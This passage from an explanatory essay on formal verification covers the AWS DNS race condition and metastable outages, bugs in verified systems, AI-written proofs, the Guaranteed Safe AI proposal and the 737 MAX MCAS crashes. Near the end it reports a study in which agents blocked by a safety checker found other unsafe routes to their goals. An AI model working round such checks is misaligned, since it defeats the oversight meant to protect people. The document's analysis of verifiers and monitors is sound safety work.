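A state consists of the value of every variable and each process's position in its code at one moment. The model moves to a new state each time a process takes a step. An interleaving is one order in which several processes can take their steps. Two processes with three steps each have 20 interleavings, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six positions go to the first process. Three processes with three steps each have 1,680, and two processes with ten steps each have 184,756. But many interleavings pass through the same states, so the checker stores each state it reaches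 and explores from it only once.

The engineer also supplies an invariant, and the checker tests it in every state. If the invariant fails in some state, the checker prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample. If the search finishes without a failure, the invariant holds in every state the model can reach. The checker explores different orders of events regardless of how likely they are, including those in which one enactor stalls for a long time. This is a large advantage over testing when the dangerous order is rare.

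*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) builds such a model from AWS's published account, using a checker called Spin. The model has one planner and two enactors instead of AWS's three. Each plan goes to one enactor, which compares it with the current plan, applies it, and then deletes only plans much older than the one it just applied. Younas's first invariant was that the DNS record must still be valid whenever the current plan is older than the newest plan ever applied. Spin found a violation after 34,440 steps.

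In the counterexample, the faster enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, leaving plan 3 because it is still recent. The slower enactor then applies plan 3. When the faster one resumes its clean-up, it deletes plan 3 and the record becomes empty. Younas then tried a simpler invariant:

□ (current > 0 → ¬deleted[current])

The formula requires that in every state (□), the current plan, if there is one, has not been deleted. It failed in essentially the same way. Younas fixed the model by making the problematic statements atomic, so that no other process can act between them.

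Murat Demirbas asked ChatGPT to translate this model into TLA+, another modelling language, and described the result in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*. The translation treated all of an enactor's work as one atomic step, which removed the race. When Demirbas split the work into three steps (receive a plan, apply it, clean up), the race returned and violated the invariant that the active plan must never be deleted. In his simplified model, an enactor no longer compared its plan with the current one and checked only that its plan still existed.

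The choice of atomic steps is therefore an assumption about the world, and the result of model checking, like that of a proof, can depend on such assumptions. If a team had modelled the enactor as one step, the model checker would have found no fault in a system that could fail.

Neither model includes the rollback copy, which AWS had not yet described when Younas wrote. In Younas's model, applying any later plan makes the DNS record valid again. Both models therefore reproduce the deletion but not the condition that stopped the automation from repairing it. To find that condition, an engineer would have had to model the rollback copy and check a different kind of property, namely that an empty record is always eventually refilled.

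### Was the invariant obvious only afterwards?

Younas concedes that he already knew what had gone wrong. This is a fair objection to his first invariant, which mentions an older plan replacing a newer one, because anyone who thought of that condition would have nearly found the bug.

The objection is weaker against the second invariant, "Never delete the records that customers are using." This is a natural rule for anyone writing a clean-up routine. An engineer could have written it when designing the clean-up, without knowing how such a deletion might happen, because the model checker searches for the ways it could.

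The DynamoDB team had formal models of other parts of the database but not of this one. After the outage they built one in TLA+ and found that the original design was correct. The code had drifted from the design in small details over the years. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard concedes that a model made at the start would not necessarily have helped. Checking a model against the code after every change could have helped, but that is much more work. The team used Amazon Q, an AI assistant, to compare their new model with the code that was running on the day of the outage. Some of the differences it found were only simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race condition. The team corrected the code, repeated the comparison, and had the fix in every region by 28 October.

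The drift makes the fault hard to classify. It looks like an evaluation gap when compared with the original design, because that design could cope with a slow enactor and the later code could not. But there is also a model gap, because the engineers implicitly and wrongly assumed that no enactor would fall so far behind. The original design was safe without this assumption, but later changes made the system depend on it, apparently without anyone deciding that it should.

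### After the address came back

Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 AM, but most of the disruption was still to come. It started in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager oversees the physical servers that host them. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the server's state every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. EC2 could not start new virtual machines on servers without a lease, though virtual machines that were already running kept running normally.

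When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to set up new leases with servers across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result congestive collapse, a state in which a system is fully busy but finishes almost no useful work.

AWS did not publish the figures, but hypothetical ones show how this can happen. Suppose a manager handles leases for 60,000 servers. Each lease lasts five minutes, and the manager starts to renew it after three. A renewal takes one millisecond and a new lease takes ten. In normal operation the manager makes about 333 renewals a second, so it is busy a third of the time.

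Now suppose every lease has expired. Setting up 60,000 new ones takes 600 seconds, but an attempt expires if it is not complete within 300. The manager processes attempts in order of arrival and does not discard expired ones. After 300 seconds, it has set up 30,000 leases. The other 30,000 servers try again, and their new attempts join the queue behind their expired ones. The manager wastes the next 300 seconds on the expired attempts. Renewals for the 30,000 good leases are also stuck behind these, so those leases expire too.

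After ten minutes no server has a lease, and every attempt is already too old when it reaches the front of the queue. The servers add 200 attempts a second and the manager handles 100, so the wait keeps growing. The system will never recover by itself, even though nothing is broken and the original fault is gone.

A shorter interruption would have been harmless. If only 10,000 leases had expired, the manager would have replaced them in a little over two minutes, and no renewal would have waited long enough for its lease to run out. Emptying the queue and then admitting 10,000 servers at a time would restore all 60,000 in about 12 minutes.

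AWS's engineers did much the same. They had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other measures first. At 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease.

The recovery then overloaded another component, Network Manager, which sends each new virtual machine the settings it needs to communicate with others. Network Manager now had hours of delayed updates to deliver. From 6:21 AM, the delays were so long that new machines started by EC2 could not reach the network. Network Manager returned to normal at 10:36 AM.

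These half-connected machines disrupted a third system, the health checks that test whether machines behind a load balancer can respond. A new machine without its network settings failed the check, passed a later one and could fail again. The load balancer service removed machines from DNS after each failure, even though many were healthy, and put them back after each success. The constant changes slowed the health-check system, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which took whole groups of data centres out of service for some load balancers. The remaining machines could not always carry the traffic. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off automatic failover, and the healthy capacity returned to service.

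Other automation made the outage worse. Redshift, a data analysis service, replaces machines whose credentials have expired. The outage stopped credentials from refreshing, so Redshift started replacing machines but couldn't launch the new ones, and some customers' clusters were unavailable until 4:05 AM on 21 October. The customer support website moved to another region as planned. Its designers had prepared for the account database failing to respond, but the database returned incorrect responses, which locked legitimate customers out.

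### Metastable failure

A metastable failure is an overload that a feedback loop sustains after the original trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) developed the definition. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a loss of capacity, overloads the system. The overload then sets off the feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, which adds work or reduces capacity further.

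Huang and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Let C be the system's normal capacity, and suppose feedback can multiply the load by at most w and divide the capacity by at most v. If the normal load is below C/(wv), the system always recovers once the trigger ends. Clients that retry each failed request at most twice can triple the load, so if capacity doesn't fall (v = 1), the system is safe when its normal load is below C/3. If retries are unlimited, w has no upper bound and no load is safe.

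Operators often exceed the safe level on purpose because doing so saves money. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90 per cent of them. But if the cache fails, the database gets ten times the load it can carry.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found metastable failures behind at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the cases they studied. These counts are rough because many reports were vague and the researchers had to use their judgement. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, welcomed the 2021 paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and others had long known about such problems (Brooker, 2021).

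*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at least in a simple model of queues, a failure can outlast its trigger only if there is a feedback loop. Without a loop, each output depends on a limited number of recent inputs, so a trigger further back than that can't affect it. In the paper's example of a system with a loop, a server handles three requests a round. A burst of ten arrives, the waiting requests time out, and clients send three repeats every round. The queue then stays at ten forever, even if nobody sends a new request.

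The lease collapse fits the definition closely. Its trigger, the loss of DynamoDB, ended at 2:25 AM, but the manager was still making no progress almost two hours later, and it recovered only after engineers cut the load and cleared the queues. The other stages fit less well:

- The empty DNS record persisted because the enactors could not write a new one. There was no overload and no feedback loop.
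- Network Manager had a large backlog, but nothing in AWS's account suggests that the backlog generated more work. It looks like an ordinary overload.
- The health checks did have a feedback loop, because removals and returns slowed the checks and slow checks caused more removals. But engineers switched failover off an hour before Network Manager recovered, so nobody knows whether the loop would have outlasted its trigger.

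Three days after the outage, Aleksey Charapko, who worked on the 2022 study, said he would not be surprised if it was at least partly metastable, and that AWS had a dedicated team working on such failures (Payette, 2025, *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*). Five months earlier, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Amazon's research site, had described how to combine mathematical models, simulators and emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable. So the company knew about this type of failure but had evidently not found this instance of it.

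### Limiting what automation may remove

AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race, and promised extra protection against incorrect plans. For EC2, it is building tests of the lease manager's recovery to supplement its existing scale tests. It will also make its network update system accept less new work as the queue grows. The recovery tests seem the most valuable of these measures, because the collapse depended on whether leasing the whole fleet took longer than an attempt stayed valid, and engineers can measure both times before anything fails.

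For load balancers, AWS is adding a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. Suppose a service has 100 machines and needs 70 to carry its traffic, and a faulty health check wrongly marks 50 of them as failed. Without a limit, the load balancer removes all 50 and the rest are overloaded. If it can remove only 20, the other 80 keep the service working. But if the 50 machines have actually failed, the limit leaves 30 of them in service, and more than a third of requests go to machines that cannot answer. The limit is a good choice if a sudden mass failure is more likely to be a fault in the checks than in the machines. It applies to each load balancer separately, so many of them together could still remove a large share of a region's capacity.

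In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose controlling the order of removals instead of their number. They studied an incident at a large gaming company, where a manager program had to keep a minimum number of machines active. When a machine missed its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. Machines went to sleep at once but took time to wake. After a few machines crashed, the others became overloaded and missed their signals, so the manager put them to sleep too. Their replacements faced an even heavier load and soon missed their own signals. The number of active machines kept going up and down, even after the crashed ones had recovered.

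Their remedy is to make every removal provisional and delay it until replacements are working. In this case the delay has to be longer than the time to wake a machine plus the time the manager waits for a signal. If those are 60 and 10 seconds, the manager should wait more than 70 seconds before putting anything to sleep. They proved that the redesigned manager always recovers once the crashes stop, assuming that overload ends as soon as enough machines are active. The proof required an estimate of how long waking takes, but it did not require knowing that overloaded machines miss signals, which nobody had foreseen in the original failure. In Virginia, waking took hours longer when Network Manager fell behind, so a fixed delay based on a normal day would have been too short.

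Hochstein points out in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) that the velocity control is more automation and can fail in new ways. He doesn't oppose it, but wants equal investment in people who can handle failures nobody predicted and in controls they can use, such as the switch that disabled failover. Howard described a similar trade-off in the DNS system. Most new plans only adjusted capacity and could have waited for hours, and with fewer plans the race would never have surfaced. The team considered a slow path for capacity changes and a fast one for emergencies, but an emergency path that engineers seldom use may not work when they need it.

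## Bugs in formally verified systems

Amazon's engineers concluded that the design of their DNS software had been correct but that the code had drifted from it. A proof about the code itself prevents this if engineers redo the proof after every change. Engineers have written such proofs for some demanding programs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the one for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input. But other verified programs have crashed, lost data and returned wrong answers, usually because the proof relied on something outside the proved code.

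### What a proof checker confirms

To prove something about a program, an engineer first describes the program and its surroundings with definitions in a formal language, then states the desired property as a theorem. The proof is a series of steps from the definitions to the theorem. A program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows the rules of logic. In two widely used systems, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, a small core called the kernel does this checking, and experts can inspect it closely.

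Suppose a program keeps a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 3 at each step, and an engineer wants to prove the invariant that the counter is always a multiple of 3. The invariant holds at the start because 0 is a multiple of 3, and each step preserves it because adding 3 to a multiple of 3 gives another. It therefore holds after any number of steps. A model checker that visits states one at a time could never finish checking the invariant, because there are infinitely many states.

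Suppose a program starts a counter at 0 and repeatedly adds 3, and a proof shows that the counter is always a multiple of 3. If the program stores the counter as a 16-bit signed integer, the format involved in the Ariane 5 failure, the counter reaches 32,766 after 10,922 steps. On most processors the next addition wraps round to −32,767, which is not a multiple of 3. The proof is correct, but only for integers of unlimited size.

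Engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must be correct for a theorem to apply to the running system. The Ethereum Foundation lists what this includes for one Lean proof about software that must follow the rules of RISC-V, an open processor design. Readers of that proof must trust the official description of RISC-V, the tools that translated this description and the program's own rules into Lean, any later compilation, and the wording of the theorem and its assumptions. The proof checker cannot detect an error in any of these.

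### Sixteen bugs in three systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research prototypes. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service keeps running if one crashes. The difficult part is the protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent even when servers crash or messages arrive late or out of order.

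IronFleet (34,000 lines of code) uses the MultiPaxos protocol, and Verdi (54,000 lines) uses Raft. Their developers set out to prove linearizability, which means that clients get the same results as if a single server handled their requests one at a time. Chapar (20,000 lines) is a key-value store with a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. In all three systems, unverified code connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

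The researchers read the source code and documentation, worked out what each proof assumed, and tried to break the assumptions. They built a fuzzer, a program that creates disturbances at random, which reordered and duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system they looked for it in the other two, and they also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16:

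| System | Specification | Interface code | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Chapar's servers sent updates to each other over UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, but the algorithm behind the proof assumed a reliable network. In the researchers' test, client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers A's first update again. The server checks only that everything an update depends on has arrived before applying it. The old update passes this check, so the server overwrites "Request" with "NA". Client C then reads "Reply" from one key but "NA" from the other, instead of the "Request" that B was answering.

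One of Verdi's bugs was in code that Coq had generated from a proved function. When a server comes back after a crash, the leading server lists the log entries that server missed. The function built this list by calling itself once for each entry, and each call used some stack memory. If the returning server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack overflowed and the leader crashed. The proof covered the list that the function returns but not the memory needed to build it. The service has several servers so that it can tolerate the crash of one, but in a live system the returning server could have crashed the others one after another.

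The worst of the tool bugs made IronFleet's verifier accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. A build tool ran the verifier on each file and read its output. If the prover (the component that does the reasoning) crashed, the output contained a line reporting no errors followed by one reporting the crash, and the build tool stopped reading after the first line. The prover did crash in practice, because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries and it could not start.

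IronFleet's specification also omitted a guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once. The code discarded duplicate requests, but the researchers disabled this by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. This means one request to add 1 to a counter could add 2, or any other number. IronFleet's developers confirmed the omission but did not accept that it was a bug. They already knew about it and understood linearizability not to include the guarantee. If users expect it anyway, as Fonseca and colleagues think they generally do, this is a requirement gap. The duplicated packet in Chapar is a model gap relative to the proof, although a customer would reasonably regard the interface code as part of the product.

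### No bugs in the protocols

None of the 16 bugs came from a mistake in a protocol, even though the researchers looked specifically for those and spent more than eight months on the study. They also sampled a year of confirmed bug reports from four unverified systems that do similar work. All four had protocol bugs, 12 in total.

Fonseca and colleagues take this as good evidence that verification works. A programming mistake in a verified component can reach users only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three, and they found no bugs in its interface layer.

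The same data can also be read less favourably to verification, because only 12 of the 555 bugs sampled from unverified systems, about 2 per cent, were protocol bugs. Storage code accounted for 230 and management tools for 160, and the verified prototypes had few such features. Nine of the 11 bugs in interface code made servers crash or hang. Even with a correct protocol, Verdi could also permanently lose data, because it emptied its old snapshot file before the new one was safely on disk.

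I would not put much weight on the 2 per cent, because users of mature systems have had years to find the protocol bugs, and those that remain can corrupt every copy of the data at once.

Both readings support testing what the proof assumes. The interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools where the bugs occurred typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. The researchers' testing kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. One of its tools tests a specification by deleting or altering pieces of the program and running the verifier again. If a damaged program still passes, the specification probably omits something. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool rediscovered the missing guarantee about duplicates after an average of 18 attempts for one, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third.

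### Undecidable questions

Careful testing of assumptions would have prevented most of these failures, but some obstacles to verification are mathematical. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever open a certain valve. For any program X that has nothing to do with the valve, we could write a new program that runs X and then opens the valve. The new program would open the valve if and only if X finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

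Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but engineers can still write programs that they know how to prove things about, and refuse to use the others. Some researchers have concluded from results like Rice's theorem that nobody could show a superintelligent AI to be safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that the same reasoning would make all programs unpredictable, although a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable.

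A related result affects controllers of physical machines. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switching, like a room that warms and cools while a thermostat turns the heater on and off. The safety question is whether the system can ever reach a bad state. An algorithm can always answer this if the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed and the controller compares them only with fixed whole numbers. If the clocks can also pause and resume, like a meter that records a pump's total running time, no algorithm works for every such system. Clocks that pause can store and manipulate numbers as a computer does, so Turing's result applies to them.

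Engineers get round this by calculating a region that is certain to contain every state the system can reach, called an overapproximation. Suppose a car travels at between 19 and 21 metres per second and its brakes slow it by between 6 and 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so it lies between about 22.6 and 36.8 metres. This proves that the car can stop before an obstacle 40 metres away, even if its exact speed is unknown. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the calculation can't show whether the car will stop in time.

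### The cost of covering every case

In principle, a model checker can visit every state of a controller with finite memory, but the number of states grows as quickly as the number of flight-plan attribute combinations did. Twenty sensors with ten possible readings each have 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to check at a million a second. Model checkers use many shortcuts, but each extra component can still multiply the work. Proofs avoid the enumeration but require skilled labour. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, or about 435 lines of C per person per year.

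Neural networks are hard to verify for a different reason. An early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks, each with 300 internal units. Each unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any given combination of units passing numbers on, a network reduces to simple linear formulas, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

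In 2017 Reluplex, a solver from Stanford, avoided most of these cases and proved some useful properties, such as that one of the networks advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Some of the proofs took hours, even though the networks were far smaller than a modern language model. The proofs also covered only the advice given at one moment. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers have to add a model of how both aircraft move and how quickly the drone responds, which makes the combined model a hybrid system.

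More computing power doesn't help with the limit that the turnstile's leaking damper illustrated, which is that no proof shows that M matches W.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs took so much labour that only a few critical programs had them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because an AI's mistakes matter less in proof-writing than in most tasks, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI tries again. AI also increases the demand for proofs. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that programmers no longer fully understand the code that AI agents write for them and need some other reason to trust it.

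The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses small test programs to feed libraries random inputs. The researchers turned the outcome each test looks for into a theorem, Claude wrote the proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

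EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a model of how Linux behaves, a fixed amount of memory, and a single-threaded program, which runs one sequence of instructions with nothing else changing its data.

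According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed, including an overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The model does not cover threads, libraries loaded while a program is running, or hardware faults.

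A proof about compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gave this as a main reason for verifying compiled code for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip's group proved the behaviour of a complete Linux process from start to finish. A model with a fixed memory budget should also expose faults like the stack overflow in Verdi, since running out of memory would count as a crash under the theorem. The duplicated-packet bug in Chapar would still go undetected unless the model included an unreliable network.

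"Does not crash" is a convenient property because it needs little explanation and applies to almost any program, but it is weak. A library that returned the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy the theorem unless the test happened to check the answer. Proving stronger properties requires someone to write down what the right answer is. Most software has no published standard that does this, but zlib, a compression library, has one for its data format, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows it.

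Proofs that take little effort to produce could also help with two older problems. Engineers could redo a proof after every code change, which might have caught the drift in Amazon's enactors. They could also make thousands of attempts to prove a deliberately damaged program correct, the test that exposed the hole in IronFleet's specification.

### Well-formed and faithful specifications

A formal specification is well-formed if it follows the grammar of its language, and faithful if it means what its author intended. Software can automatically check whether a specification is well-formed, but not whether it is faithful, because the author's intention is not written in the formal language. If AI also writes the specification, a mistake in it can lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

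*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and restrict what AI agents do. On one benchmark, language models translated English instructions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The output was usually well-formed, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. The search for studies ended in May 2026, so newer models may well do better. The reviewers rate the evidence for most of their main claims as very weak, since each rests on one or two studies.

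Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, collect similar results from other benchmarks. An agent wrote statements of graduate-level mathematics in Lean, and 89.5 per cent of them compiled but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the mathematics. Another team asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used database. The model passed every check, but it was essentially the textbook version of etcd's protocol and reflected little of etcd's code.

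A false claim can become provable if it rests on an impossible assumption, as happened when a formalizer, an AI model that translates mathematics into Lean, received the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The formalizer declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the statement became a theorem. Similarly, an assumption in M that can never be true makes a safety claim provable whether or not the system is safe.

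Engineers can check for this fault by having the checker prove that at least one case satisfies all the assumptions. They can also run a formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this comparison as a low-effort way to catch translation errors. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the field but takes little confidence from the label "formally verified", because people use it for so many different things.

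### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal in this area, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), would verify what AI systems do in the world as well as their code. A world model (M in the turnstile notation) describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification (R) states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

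Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs would be about symbols, not the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked part of the landing system of the Perseverance Mars rover, but their result covered faults in the system's internal design, not the landing itself. Dickson thinks the threats that matter most are far harder to model. One of the proposal's examples is a DNA synthesis machine that makes a sequence only after a proof that the risk of harm is below some limit. Predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating human bodies over years, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

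In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related complaint that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out the threats directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model has to be sound rather than exact. A model is sound if everything it predicts is true, even if it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The braking calculation above is sound in this sense. A guarantee can also limit the probability of an event instead of ruling it out. Every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and in this one they are at least written down where others can examine them.

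The reply also proposes to verify only a short way ahead and to keep a simpler, trusted controller in reserve. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 60 metres away, and the trusted controller can slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second, which stops it within 34 metres. If an AI driver holds its speed for one second, 40 metres will remain, which is enough for the trusted controller to stop the car, so the verifier allows it. Another second at that speed would leave only 20 metres, so the verifier blocks it and the trusted controller brakes, without anyone having to prove anything about the AI driver.

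On ice the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and the car would need 100 metres to stop. A runtime monitor, which compares measurements with the model's predictions, might detect the ice only when braking began, with 40 metres left. The designers could include ice in the model from the start. A wider model is more likely to be sound, but it makes the machine less useful, because the car would then have to be travelling at less than 13 metres per second with 40 metres left, even on a dry road.

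How well the proposal works therefore depends on whether a model can be broad enough to be true while still permitting useful actions. For trains, aircraft and cars on known roads, decades of measurements can supply the limits, and the co-author's reply cites aviation and railways as existing uses. For DNA synthesis, a model broad enough to cover everything biologists don't know about new viruses would probably forbid most new sequences. Dickson's objection seems right about DNA synthesis but weaker as a general argument.

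As of late 2026, the verifier has improved enormously, at least for proofs about software, but world models and safety specifications have not kept up. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reported the launch of Theorem and a benchmark called CLEVER, on which every AI method struggled to produce fully verified programs. Sixteen months later, Theorem and Anthropic had proofs for 123 libraries. However, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an entire task performed by a language-model agent.

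They also describe a study in which a checker blocked 94 per cent of the unsafe actions that agents attempted during customer transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes to the goal. This is only one study, but it shows a difficulty that the braking example obscures. An agent halfway through a refund or a booking change may have no equivalent to braking, which is a simple and usually safe fallback for a car.

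## The Boeing 737 MAX: assumptions about how pilots respond

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while someone diagnoses a fault, so its designers often rely on the pilots as the fallback. The pilots are part of the environment for software that shares the controls with them, so M includes assumptions about what they will notice, how fast they will react and which switch they will use. Boeing made such assumptions when it added a new function to the 737 MAX, and crews did not behave as expected. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

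### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. According to a review of the aircraft by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), this makes the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some extreme manoeuvres, such as near a stall. Boeing's remedy included a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by rotating the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like the older model that pilots would need no simulator training.

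MCAS operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer by a set amount. Pilots could reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS made another full movement, regardless of where the stabilizer already was.

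The original design allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer up to 0.6 degrees per activation. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail has less effect, and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could move at most 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction.

Suppose the stabilizer can move 4.2 degrees before reaching its stop, each MCAS activation moves it 2.5 degrees, and the pilot reverses 2 degrees each time. Each cycle leaves the stabilizer half a degree closer to its stop, and the fifth activation drives it there. If the pilot only taps the trim switch, the stabilizer reaches its stop on the second activation. If the pilot never touches the switch, MCAS activates only once, because it reset only after a pilot used electric trim. A small correction could therefore leave the stabilizer closer to its stop than no correction would.

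Boeing also had to disable an older safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts electric nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so on the MAX, pulling back no longer stopped MCAS from trimming the nose down.

### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, engineers in Bali had fitted a replacement sensor on the left side. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, so it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall) started at take-off and continued until landing. MCAS activated 12 times. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds the captain recognised that the stabilizer was moving by itself and cut its electric power with two switches. The crew flew on, adjusting the stabilizer with a hand wheel. The captain did not mention the stick shaker or the switches in the maintenance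 log.

A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The stick shaker started again, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. For about five minutes the captain reversed most of each MCAS movement. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist, read it aloud and answered air traffic control.

The captain then handed over control without mentioning the need to keep trimming. The flight recorder gives the stabilizer's position in units, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down. It stood at 5.4 when the next activation began:

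| MCAS starts (UTC) | Runs for | Position reached | First officer trims back for | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 5 s | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | not given |

The first officer pulled on the column with a force that rose from 65 pounds to 93, and later to more than 100. Certification rules allow no more than 75 pounds, even for a short time. MCAS activated once more at 23:31:53, and the recording ended a second later. The errors had accumulated over successive activations, and each short correction allowed MCAS to activate again.

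### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell crews how a false sensor reading could move the stabilizer. Pilots were to cut electric power to the stabilizer and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Until Boeing changed the software, safety still depended on pilots responding quickly and correctly.

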